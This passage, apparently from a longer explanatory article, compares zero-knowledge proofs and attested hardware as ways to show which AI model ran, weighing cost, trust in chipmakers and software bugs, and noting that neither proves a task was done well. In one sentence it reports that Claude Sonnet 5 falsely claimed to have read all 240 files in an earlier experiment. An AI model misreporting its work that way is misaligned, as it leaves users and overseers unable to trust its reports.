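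For large models, the main difference is cost. A zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than the original run, because the prover has to express an enormous number of calculations in a form the verifier can check. Attested hardware usually runs the model at close to normal speed. If a proof costs 1,000 times as much as the run, an answer that costs two cents to produce would cost $20 to prove, and an agent may call its model hundreds of times in one job. Paying $20 might be acceptable for a single decision about a large escrow payment, but not for a 99-cent customer-service conversation.

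Attestation is cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof but requires the parties to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust, but it depends on the software that creates and checks it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* warns that a bug in one step of such a system can silently invalidate every proof it produces. The company is therefore using Lean to verify code from these systems.

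Neither method shows that the agent completed its task. In the earlier experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely reported having read all 240 files. A zero-knowledge proof could correctly show that the model produced that report, but the report would still be false. Such a proof could also be correct when a model recommends a bad hotel or writes faulty code.

Proof of execution is more useful when the dispute is about which program ran. A customer who pays for an expensive model could use it to confirm that the vendor didn't substitute a cheaper one. In the travel contract, attestation could show that the agreed expert rated the Aurora using the agreed prompt and photographs. The family would still have to rely on the expert's judgement that the hotel deserved an 8.
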